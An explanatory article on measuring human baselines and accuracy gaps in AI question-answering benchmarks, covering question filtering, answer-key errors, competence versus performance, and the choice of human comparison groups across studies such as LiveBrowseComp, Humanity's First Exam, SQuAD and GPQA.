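# Human baselines for question answering: measuring the accuracy gap between AI systems and people

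## Human baselines and the accuracy gap

A question answering system is a computer program that answers questions. Most such systems now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, and many also accept pictures. Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. Scoring requires an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. For multiple-choice questions, the key is a list of letters. Short written answers are harder to score because a person or program has to decide whether "12" and "twelve eggs" are the same answer. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual perception, used a second language model to compare each answer with a verified one, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spacing.

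A system's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. This number is hard to interpret alone, since 70% might be poor on a test that most children pass but impressive on one that specialists fail. It can be compared with a human baseline, which is the measured accuracy of a stated group of people answering the same questions under stated conditions. The accuracy gap is the system's accuracy minus the human baseline.

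In an invented example, a system answers 84 of 100 test questions correctly. A group of adults recruited online answers the same questions and averages 79 correct, scored with the same key. The accuracy gap is 84 − 79 = 5 percentage points. If the adults had averaged 90, the gap would have been −6, with the minus sign showing that people did better.

Studies from 2026 found gaps in both directions. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) found that people outperformed every model tested on spatial puzzles solved by clicking and dragging. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that the strongest models outperformed people on questions about real photographs of objects on a table.

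Researchers have often reported human baselines without stating the group or the conditions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, examined well-known claims that software had overtaken people and found some with no information on how many people took the test or where they came from. One such claim, about classifying images, was based on one person's performance. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the tests given to the people and the AI system.

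### What people want to know from a gap

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, lists reasons for comparing people with machines, from explaining the human mind to replacing human labour, and notes that those who make the comparison do not always state their reason. In question answering, an accuracy gap is usually used to settle one of four issues, and a baseline that suits one issue can be useless for another.

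A common claim is that a system beats a typical person. Testing it requires people without special training who resemble the population "typical" refers to. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a baseline of this kind, in which nine people with no specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its web page said that people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but its makers have since struck through that sentence. The 1.8-point gap amounts to roughly four questions on a test of about 200.

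A human baseline has to be measured, even when the questions are chosen to be easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts selected partly for their simplicity, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Those scores would put the models ahead of people if people miss one question in ten, but behind them if people miss one in a hundred.

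To show that a system beats experts, the baseline has to come from experts. If specialists average 93 on the invented test, the gap becomes −9, although the system and the questions are the same. No single kind of expert covers a test that ranges over law, chemistry and music, so researchers must either send each question to people in its field or accept a score that partly reflects how experts do outside their own fields. Researchers who compare medical systems with physicians must also decide what the physicians may look up.

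A third use is to check that a benchmark is solvable at all. If no system gets past 60%, the questions may be hard, or they may be ambiguous, or the key may be wrong. Here the average person is beside the point, and what counts is whether somebody can reach the keyed answer to each question. A handful of capable people may be enough. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports three participants who scored between 94.1% and 97.6% on 85 visual questions, five for each of 17 tasks, where the best model it tested, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Three people are too few to say much about the average adult, but they do show that the tasks have answers that people can find. (GPT-5.5 is also no longer a leading model.)

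Su and colleagues applied the solvability check to every question separately, keeping a question only if three people independently got it right. The best model solved 65.6% of the 2,876 remaining questions, where a question counted as solved if any of three tries succeeded. The three people's perfect score is a product of the selection, and new people would probably score lower. A question that one person in ten gets wrong still has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of being kept. The researchers also removed questions that models already found easy, which lowers the models' scores. Their procedure is therefore good evidence that people can solve the questions, but the difference of about −34 points between the best model's score and a perfect score doesn't measure how far ahead people are.

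Finally, an employer may want to know whether a system could do a given job. This needs the most specific baseline, which is the people who now do the work, using their normal tools on questions like those that come up in the job. General exams are a poor substitute. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, an article about a benchmark of very hard academic questions, notes that mathematics makes up 41% of that exam, so a score on it is almost no help in choosing a model for writing, project management or customer service. The article recommends writing one's own test from the tasks one needs done. This advice also applies to human baselines, because a professor's score on the exam would be just as poor a guide to how well the professor would do in customer service.

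### Performance and competence

Suppose the adults who averaged 79 on the invented test had worked out 85 of the answers, but tapped the wrong option on a small phone screen for six of them. Their performance (what they scored on the day) is 79, but their competence (what they are able to do) is closer to 85. The system leads by 5 points when compared with their performance and trails by 1 when compared with their competence.

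The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1960s. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected it. Firestone defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Infants may likewise know more about gravity than they show when they drop their toys with no apparent concern for it. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Poor control of their hands may have been hiding what they knew.

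Removing an obstacle does not always let the weaker side succeed. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, and one explanation is that they have the wrong vocal tract for it. So researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone argues that this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because it rules out one superficial explanation.

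Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between machines and people fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. His examples come from image recognition, but the second method applies directly to question answering. Image classifiers had labelled certain abstract patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which looked absurd. But the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list of labels, while people could say whatever they liked. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list too, they chose the machine's label more often than chance. Similarly, a system that must choose among four options is taking a different test from a person who may write anything.

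A machine's failure, like a person's, does not always show a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a wording chosen to avoid crediting machines with human-style knowledge. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student can freeze from anxiety. They complain that researchers accept that language models can perform well without competence but forget that competent models can also perform badly. Their best example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hard cases better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen added a few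 worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, so the difference in preparation had accounted for the people's lead.

This supports the view that a fair test should remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. On that view, the six slips on the phone screen should not count, and the researcher should have used a bigger screen.

The rival view is that a baseline should record what people actually do, slips included. Buckner gives the main argument for it. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability, and he wants researchers to appraise human intelligence "warts and all". Real people misread questions, get tired and guess. A researcher who excuses every such error will end up with a baseline that no living person has reached. Buckner also worries that competence is an elastic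 notion: two researchers can construe it differently, and what is really a disagreement about what matters then looks like a disagreement about evidence. A score has no such trouble, provided that nobody claims too much for it. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract puzzles, presents its average as what a paid online worker typically achieves at a given rate of pay. (Buckner is no defender of sloppy conditions, though. He objects just as firmly to tests that give people advantages the machine did not have.)

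Recording what people do also has a weakness, because they may not do it well. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a study by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's responses to be of good or very good quality, against 22% of the physicians'. These ratings measure quality rather than accuracy, but accuracy baselines can have the same problem. The figures are a reasonable guide to the answers a person would have got on Reddit, but a poor guide to what a physician can do. In Collins's view, the mediocrity of the human is often more striking in such comparisons than the competence of the AI.

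Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose of the baseline is clear. Firestone is interested in whether machines and people process things alike, which he separates from the engineering goal of building a machine that works. Cowley and colleagues use fatigue as an example. Tiredness belongs in the baseline when researchers want to learn whether software does better than people at exhausting work, but they should try to prevent it when they want to see who can learn a new category from one example. So a baseline for a job should generally include the obstacles that the job has, and a check that questions are solvable should remove as many as possible.

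A baseline for the typical person is awkward to define because it could measure whether an ordinary adult can answer a question or whether they actually do. Both are reasonable measures, but their results can differ, so a researcher has to choose one and state which it is.

Slips should be scored by the same rule for people and AI systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in judging a model. One is too readily inferring human-like abilities from its output. The other is dismissing an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way, or holding the model to a standard that people wouldn't meet either. Evaluators can easily make the second error by excusing people's slips while counting the system's.

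### The parts of a baseline

A single figure such as 79% depends on a series of decisions, and a different choice at any of them could have produced another figure. In rough order, whoever builds a baseline has to settle:

1. the questions, and the answer key that decides which answers are right;
2. the people: who they are, and whether their scores become an average, a majority vote or a best result;
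3. the instructions and practice they get, the tools they may use, and the number of tries;
4. the time limit and the pay, including what happens to someone who runs out of time;
5. the scoring of questions that come back without an answer;
6. the treatment of people who leave before the end;
7. the treatment of people who stop paying attention, or who quietly ask an AI system for the answers;
8. the number of people and questions, the uncertainty that this leaves in the score, and a written protocol that fixes the other choices before anyone starts.

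## Choosing the questions and checking the answer key

The choice of questions can determine in advance whether people or an AI system will score higher on a test. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, shows how large this effect can be. The study collected three human judgments on each puzzle and grouped the puzzles by how many judgments were correct. The table compares the accuracy of people and Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized language model, in each group. The human scores, the top row and the gaps are calculated from the paper's figures.

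| Puzzles | Number | People (%) | Aya Expanse 32B (%) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 54.0 | 32.9 | −21.1 |
| No judgment correct | 43 | 0 | 17.8 | +17.8 |
| One correct | 47 | 33.3 | 25.5 | −7.8 |
| Two correct | 53 | 66.7 | 36.8 | −29.9 |
| All three correct | 57 | 100 | 46.8 | −53.2 |

A researcher who used only the bottom row would put the model 53 points behind people, and one who used only the 43 puzzles that people missed would put it 18 points ahead. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of those 43. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and found no single cause for the model's success. It seemed better at producing candidate answers and choosing between them.

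The scores of 0 and 100 in the human column are partly due to luck. Three new people would solve some of the 43 questions scored 0 and miss some of the 57 scored 100.

### Filtering by failure

Researchers often build benchmarks from questions that models have already failed. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2,500-question academic test, excludes any question that an AI system answered correctly during the testing phase, according to Neuroscience News. Researchers filter questions this way because a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to rank models. But the filtering can make comparisons with human scores misleading, because nobody removes the questions that people answered correctly.

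Suppose a system and a person each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If a researcher keeps only the 200 questions the system missed, the person gets about 80% of them right, and the system, if it repeats its answers, gets none. The measured gap is about −80 points, although the two are equally accurate on the full set. Keeping only the 200 questions the person missed would produce a gap of about +80. Real distortions are smaller because questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too, as the Dutch puzzles show, but they still count against whichever side's mistakes were used to choose the questions.

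This bias is strongest for the models the researchers used to filter the questions. A later model will share only some of those models' mistakes, so it will score higher even if it is no better overall. Part of the rise in scores on a filtered benchmark therefore comes from newer models making different mistakes from the filter models. Anyone who uses such a benchmark to track the accuracy gap over several years will overestimate how fast AI systems improved relative to people.

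Researchers can also select questions by whether people answered them correctly. *HumanSightBench* includes only questions that three people had answered correctly. This shifts the measured gap in people's favor, while dropping questions that people find easy shifts it in the system's favor.

A simple precaution is to choose questions without looking at anyone's answers, for example by drawing them at random from an existing exam or from search engine queries. If filtering is necessary, the people and models that do it should be different from those being compared. This prevents lucky or unlucky answers during filtering from biasing the comparison, but it doesn't remove the bias toward questions that one side finds hard. Also reporting scores on the unfiltered pool would let readers see how large that bias is.

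### LiveBrowseComp

Old questions can favour an AI system even without any filter, because it may have learned the answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this for web search. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers normally take a long search to find. The researchers suspected that AI systems were guessing many of these answers from memory and using the web to confirm them.

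Models first answered BrowseComp questions closed-book, without search, documents or other tools. MiniMax M2.5 scored highest, with 44.5% correct. This figure counts a question as solved if any of four tries was right, so accuracy on a single try would be lower. With search, the same model reached 73.0% by the same count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 69.8% with search but only 20.4% without it. The two models score similarly with search, although MiniMax M2.5 owes far more of its score to knowledge from training.

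In a second experiment, the researchers had models search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the correct answer. Six models averaged 26.1% closed-book, without searching, but only 6.2% when they searched this library. The researchers take this as evidence that models rely on the web for confirmation and go wrong when they can't get it. That is plausible, but the library still contained documents chosen because they looked relevant but were useless. Those documents might have misled people too, but nobody tested people in this condition.

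The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. They took the facts from six regularly updated sources, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and avoided events famous enough for a model to have learned about quickly. In one question, the solver has to identify a recent short film from hints about its two production companies and its subject. Every model scored below 2% on the new set when tested closed-book.

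To see whether the new questions were harder, the researchers recruited a separate group of people to work on both sets using only web search. Each person had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and spent about as long on each set. The systems did much worse on the new set. The table shows four of the eleven systems, with each score averaged over four tries.

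| System | BrowseComp (%) | Gap from people's 30% | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Gap from people's 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | +47.3 | 41.5 | +10.5 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | +42.1 | 43.2 | +12.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | +21.4 | 37.6 | +6.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | +30.4 | 28.0 | −3.0 |

The paper describes the fall as 25 to 40 points. The individual scores in its results give a wider and somewhat lower range, from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of 28.6. That is still enough to wipe out most of the systems' lead, and three of the eleven end up slightly behind people. (Newer models have since replaced most of these systems, so the scores are no guide to how well AI searches now.)

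Whether memory is an unfair advantage depends on what the gap is meant to show. A user who wants the answer doesn't care whether the system remembered it or looked it up, so for that user GPT 5.4's gap of +42 on BrowseComp is real. But it is a poor measure of how much better the system is at searching. The new questions measure that better, because neither the system nor the people can know the recent facts in advance.

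The human score of 31% needs more careful interpretation because the researchers partly determined it when they built the test. They gave each candidate question to three annotators and kept it only if none of them solved it within 30 minutes. Suppose an annotator has a 10% chance of solving each question in one half of the candidate set within that time and a 50% chance for each question in the other half, for an average of 30%. The screen keeps 0.9³ = 73% of the harder questions and 0.5³ = 12.5% of the easier ones, so a new annotator would solve only 16% of the remaining questions within 30 minutes.

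The question writers had also practised on BrowseComp. Each had to attempt ten of its questions and solve at least two, to learn how hard to make their own. They were aiming for a human score close to BrowseComp's, and the 31% score was close. The baseline is therefore good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, which is what the researchers needed it for. It is much weaker evidence that GPT 5.4 is 12 points better than people at searching, because the researchers removed questions that people solved quickly but had no matching rule for questions that systems solved quickly.

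BrowseComp's human score has a similar history. Wei and colleagues (2025), who made the benchmark, asked for questions that another person could not solve within ten minutes and checked that several of OpenAI's models at the time failed them. Those models were far weaker than the ones in the table, so by 2026 the check on people probably mattered more than the one on models.

### Humanity's First Exam

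Kelly and colleagues had the opposite aim of finding questions that people get right and models sometimes get wrong. They began with social media posts where users shared elementary mistakes by new models. They assembled 500 trial questions from these posts, public lists of failures, and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or naming colours. They then wrote new questions for each ability so that no model could have seen them before.

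Each new question had to test only one ability, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to label it easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to fail. The "seeds" for the exam came from the 321 questions that passed. The finished version has 544 questions in 136 families of four, with each family built from one seed. In one public example, a picture shows a neon sign and the solver must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

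The filter by model failure was mild. Five models each tried a question four times, and a single error in those 20 tries was enough to include it. If every model answers a question correctly 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so a question could get in even if all five models nearly always got it right. This helps explain why the best models scored so well on the finished exam. Some of the models tested were also newer than the five used for filtering.

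The label marking a question as solvable without special knowledge is a reviewer's opinion. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four human raters also tried the seed questions independently, and that every seed question in the final set had at least three correct answers. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

If the 90.8% average covers only the seeds that were kept, it could not have been lower than 75%, however poor the raters were. A question that 70% of people can answer has a 65% chance of getting at least three correct answers from four people. When it does, those four will average 84%, but new people would still average 70%. So 90.8% probably overstates how well a fresh group would do, in the same way as the perfect human score on *HumanSightBench*.

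Even so, the leading models' single-try scores of 96% to 98% are higher. This is surprising because the exam's makers chose every question to be easy for people and hard for machines. The difference between the two figures isn't a proper accuracy gap, though, because the raters answered the seeds, while the models answered all 544 questions, including the variants.

Kelly and colleagues are mainly interested in consistency. To earn credit for a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in a row. By this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. The 5-point gap between that average and the raters' 90.8% doesn't show that people lead, because the raters tried each question only once and didn't need 16 correct answers.

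People's consistent score could be as low as 21% if they make mistakes at random, since that is the chance of getting 16 in a row right with a 90.8% chance of success each time. It could be as high as about 91% if they always fail the same few families and never the others. The models' errors do cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a consistent score of 70% if its mistakes were random, but its actual score was 92.4%. Human mistakes surely cluster too, but without repeated human tries there is no way to tell whether people are more reliable than the best models.

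The mix of questions also affects the overall score. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions had pictures and 228 had only text, and that 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. The models would score higher on an exam with the same rules and fewer pictures. There is no correct proportion of pictures in a test of simple things, so the overall score partly reflects the researchers' sense of what people do every day. Reporting separate gaps for text and picture questions would avoid this problem.

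### Counting more than one answer as correct

Once the questions exist, someone has to decide which answers count as correct. For written answers, that decision can affect people's scores more than systems' scores, as the history of two older datasets shows.

In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the passage. For each test question, they collected answers from at least three people. They calculated a human score by comparing the second person's answer with the others'. It matched one of them exactly 77.0% of the time, and scored 86.8% on a looser measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

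Most of the mismatches between people's answers and the SQuAD answer key were trivial differences in wording. For example, one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". The 23% mismatch rate therefore overstates how often people were wrong.

Adding reference answers raises people's scores even if they know no more than before, because each answer has more chances to match. Suppose 60% of people mark "monsoon trough", 30% mark the longer phrase and 10% mark another acceptable phrase. With one reference answer, a new person matches it 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. With two independent references the figure is 68%, and with three it is 79%.

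This affected the measured gap in SQuAD. With three human answers per question, a person's answer was compared only with the other two, while a system's answer was compared with all three. In the invented case, a system that answers exactly as a random person does would lead people by 11 points. A system that always gave the most popular phrase would match at least one of the three references 94% of the time and lead by 26 points. By early 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft had passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD's public leaderboard, and news outlets announced that machines could read better than people.

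Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) estimated the human score differently for Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. Annotators looked at a Wikipedia page and marked the passage that answered the query and, where possible, a short phrase within it, or marked that the page had no answer. For a few hundred queries, the researchers pooled the judgments of 25 annotators to imitate one very careful annotator. On a scale that penalizes both wrong and missing answers, single annotators scored about 58 out of 100 for short answers and 73 for passages, while the pooled annotator scored 76 and 87.

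A system scoring 65 on short answers would beat the single annotator by 7 points and trail the pooled one by 11. Both can count as human scores, but the single annotator is closer to what one person does with a query. The pooled annotator is a better estimate of what the page supports, because pooling mostly cancels out individual slips and odd choices of phrase.

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed claims that systems had outperformed people on SQuAD and on SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests. They found that the answer keys contained errors, that people and systems were scored on different sets of questions, and that too little was reported about who the people were and what they were paid. They concluded that the claims of superhuman performance were not well founded. These flaws weaken the comparisons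 but don't show that people would have won fair ones. The systems are also many generations old.

A language-model judge removes much of the penalty for wording an answer differently from the answer key, provided the same judge also marks the people's answers. The judge that marked systems' answers in *LiveBrowseComp*, for instance, had to accept reasonable abbreviations and aliases but reject imprecise or partly correct answers. If people's answers must match the key exactly while a lenient judge marks the systems' answers, the comparison again penalizes people for their wording, as it did in SQuAD.

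### Errors in the key

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Suppose it has the wrong answer for 5% of the questions. A person who is always right will score 95%, because the scorer will mark their correct answers to those questions as mistakes. Suppose a system is right on 98% of the correctly keyed questions and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 60% of the others. It scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. The measured gap is +1.1 points in the system's favour, even though the system answers fewer questions correctly than the person.

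With a corrected key, the person would score 100% and the system at most 95.1%, even if the system was right every time it disagreed with the faulty key. The gap would then be −4.9 points, so the errors in the key have moved it by 6 points.

A system may match a wrong key because it learned the same mistake from the same textbook, saw the key during training, or is related to a model that helped write the questions. People can also share a key's mistakes, especially common misconceptions. Key errors favour one side only when it shares more of them than the other does. If neither side ever matches a wrong key, the errors lower both scores by the same proportion, and the gap shrinks slightly without changing direction.

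*Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that errors in the answer key are pervasive in existing benchmarks and hide real failures. When a model scores 95% on a test with a 5% error rate, some of the misses will be the model's own mistakes, even though the key has enough errors to account for all of them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), a fuller account of the same project, presents 15 revised benchmarks with 3,000 questions in all. The researchers call these "platinum" benchmarks and count a model as passing one only if it scores 100%, a standard that would make no sense with an ordinary key.

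The problem can be much worse on hard academic questions, where few people can check the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the 2,500-question exam of that name, cites an announcement from the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If that is right, someone who answered all of those questions correctly could score as low as about 70%.

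Filtering by model failure may be part of the reason. As systems become more accurate, errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent failures. If the system from the example above answers 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, it misses 19 of the 950 sound questions (2%) and disagrees with the key on 20 of the 50 bad ones (40%). Removing every question on which the system agrees with the key leaves 39 questions, 20 of which have a wrong key. That raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 51%, and a person who is always right would score 49%.

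If a question is kept only when three capable people independently reach the keyed answer, few wrong keys will survive, apart from those that reflect a shared misconception. But this filter also biases the comparison toward people. Researchers can get the cleaner key without most of the bias by checking the questions where people disagree with the key instead of dropping them.

LiveBrowseComp checked its answer key separately from the difficulty of its questions. Verifiers opened each page that the question writer had cited and confirmed that it supported the answer. To find other possible answers, the researchers ran four models eight times each on every question, and verifiers tested each candidate against all the clues. If a second answer fitted, the question was removed. Using models this way to make a key is sensible because a person makes the final decision.

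Researchers should check the answer key in the same way whether the system or people disagreed with it. Suppose a researcher reviews only the questions that the system missed and corrects any errors in the key. The system's score can only go up. Errors remain on questions where the system happened to match a wrong answer in the key, and people may have lost points on those. The fair procedure is to review every question that either side missed or, better, a random sample of all the questions, without knowing who gave which answer.

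### Invalid questions in the UK public health benchmark

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes PubHealthBench, a multiple-choice test of UK government health guidance. A language model wrote the test's roughly 8,000 questions from official documents, each with one correct option and six wrong ones. Human experts reviewed 800 randomly chosen questions, and the researchers used their verdicts to estimate that about 5.5% of the benchmark was ambiguous or invalid.

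In most of the invalid questions, one of the other options was as good as the answer in the key. Someone who knows the subject would have to guess between the two and would match the key about half the time. The highest score to expect is therefore about 97%, which is 94.5% from the valid questions plus half of the remaining 5.5%. The models averaged 60% on the questions judged invalid, which is consistent with guessing between two good options, whereas random guessing among all seven would give 14%.

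For the human baseline, five people without public health training answered 600 questions in total and scored 88%. They could use search engines but no AI tools, and the researchers encouraged them to take no more than two minutes per question. GPT-4.5, a leading model at the time, scored 92.5% on the full benchmark without search, a gap of +4.5 points. The researchers describe the baseline as a member of the public looking something up fairly quickly, so it doesn't show how well health professionals would do.

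Harris and colleagues note that people scored 88%, about 9 points below the ceiling of 97%. That comparison works only if the questions people answered included the same share of invalid ones as the full benchmark. The gap between people and models is also fair only if both face the same kind of questions, and the models' scores on the full benchmark include invalid ones. The human sample therefore needs them too, even though nobody can be blamed for missing them.

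If people matched the key on half of the invalid questions, as an informed guesser might, their score on the valid ones would be about 90.2%. GPT-4.5's would be about 94.4%, assuming it matched the key on 60% of the invalid questions, the average for the models. Removing the invalid questions from both scores would give a gap of +4.2 points, close to the original +4.5. Removing them only from the people's score would cut the gap to +2.3, and removing them only from the model's score would raise it to +6.4.

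Answer format affected scores more than the invalid questions did. When the researchers removed the options and asked models to write their own answers, no model scored above 75%, although several had scored above 90% with options. The human baseline of 88% covers only the multiple-choice version. Every model's written score is at least 13 points below that baseline, but people would probably have scored lower without the options too.

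## Who the people are and how their scores are combined

The human baseline of 88% on PubHealthBench came from five people with no public health training. Five public health officers would probably have scored higher on the same questions, and GPT-4.5's lead would have shrunk or disappeared. The right group depends on the claim being tested. How the researcher combines several people's answers into one score can change the gap as much as the choice of people does.

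### Matching the people to the claim

Researchers often use crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, instead of a representative sample of ordinary adults, because crowd workers are quick and cheap to recruit. They are a tolerable substitute on many everyday questions, though they have had more practice at online tests than most people. University students are also easy to find and are used to exams, but they may know little about practical matters such as mortgages.

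A job title is rarely specific enough to define the comparison group for a claim about a profession. Dermatologists and anaesthetists are both doctors, but only dermatologists are a good benchmark for questions about rashes. For research-level questions, the relevant expert may be someone in the exact subfield.

A baseline drawn from children should specify their age. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that accept pictures with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, on six tasks that included vocabulary, arithmetic and mentally rotating shapes. To avoid boredom and frustration, the software chose questions to suit each child's level. A 5-year-old and a 12-year-old might therefore both get 60% of their own questions right, so raw percentages would not show the difference in their ability.

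The researchers instead estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question, on a single scale. In the basic version of their model, the chance of a correct answer is e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)). A child with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The version they used also allows for lucky guesses. With these estimates, they could predict how every child would have done on every question and compare the averages with the AI models' scores.

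This method gives everyone a score on the same test, but a 5-year-old's score on fractions is predicted rather than measured. Two-thirds of the children were Colombian and took the tests at school, while the Canadian children took them in a laboratory and the German children at home. Differences between countries could therefore be due to the setting.

### Who stood for "human" in recent papers

Few studies have as many as 1,547 participants. *Seek-and-Solve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 666 questions about pictures of daily life, meaning the common activities of the general public. Six undergraduates answered 200 of the questions and averaged 45.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 56.9% on the full set, about 11 points higher than the students.

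That difference combines results in opposite directions. The undergraduates led by 9 points on questions about where objects were in relation to each other, but trailed by 22 on working out where a photograph was taken. Recognizing a foreign street depends heavily on where a person has lived and travelled, and six students can't have visited much of the world. They also trailed by 23 points on everyday common sense, where more than a quarter of the questions concern planning and spending. People who have run a household for thirty years might have done better. The baseline is reasonable evidence about undergraduates, but weaker evidence about the general public, which is a much wider group.

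In *RAIL*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on questions about sounds. For the human baseline, 24 adults answered 640 questions, with two to five people answering each question. People came 7th overall. According to the abstract, six models exceed human performance "in general", but it would be more exact to say that they outscored these 24 adults. People's rank also varied by ability, from first in auditory processing to 18th in reasoning. One of the 32 tasks tests absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note, which few adults have. Trained musicians would presumably have scored higher on it.

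*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) gave student volunteers multiple-choice questions about series of numbers recorded over time. The students had the highest overall score and were nearly perfect at matching a description to the right line graph, a task on which every model scored close to chance. Their scores are good evidence that the graph questions are solvable, but the average adult would probably score lower, because university students see a lot of line graphs.

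### From crowd workers to PhDs

Baselines built from crowd workers became influential through GLUE, a set of nine language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave each worker brief instructions and 20 practice examples, and turned away anyone who got fewer than 65% of them right. Five workers then labelled each test example, up to 500 per task, and the majority label counted as the human answer. People averaged 87.1 over the nine tasks, against 83.9 for the best system, so the system trailed by 3.2 points. (GLUE averages accuracy with some other measures, so this is only roughly an accuracy gap.)

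Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative because the crowd workers were not experts and had little training. Results on CoLA, one of the nine tasks, support this. The task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and an earlier study had given it to five linguistics PhD students. Both studies used a majority vote of five people and a scale on which 100 is perfect agreement with the answer key. The PhD students scored 71.3 and the crowd workers 66.4. The best system scored 65.4, which is 1 point behind the crowd workers and about 6 behind the PhD students. The two groups judged different samples of sentences, so some of the 4.9-point difference between them may be due to chance.

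GLUE's successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), was stricter about who could take part. For the tasks its makers tested themselves, it admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in training, and again took a majority vote of five. The human score on those tasks is therefore that of a committee drawn from the better half of the trained workers. By 2023 systems had still overtaken the human baselines, which ranked 23rd on GLUE's public leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's, according to Tedeschi and colleagues.

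As systems improved, researchers turned to experts. GPQA, released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) restates the original GPQA scores for two groups of people. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the question's field scored 65%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

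The experts' score estimates what a specialist knows, while the outsiders' score shows that searching the web is a poor substitute for that knowledge. A system that scored 50% would trail the experts by 15 points and lead the outsiders by 16, so a headline could accurately report either comparison.

Papers often quote a third figure for the experts, 74%, which doesn't count clear mistakes that they recognized afterwards. This may be a better estimate of their competence, but it isn't comparable to a system's ordinary score, which counts all of the system's mistakes.

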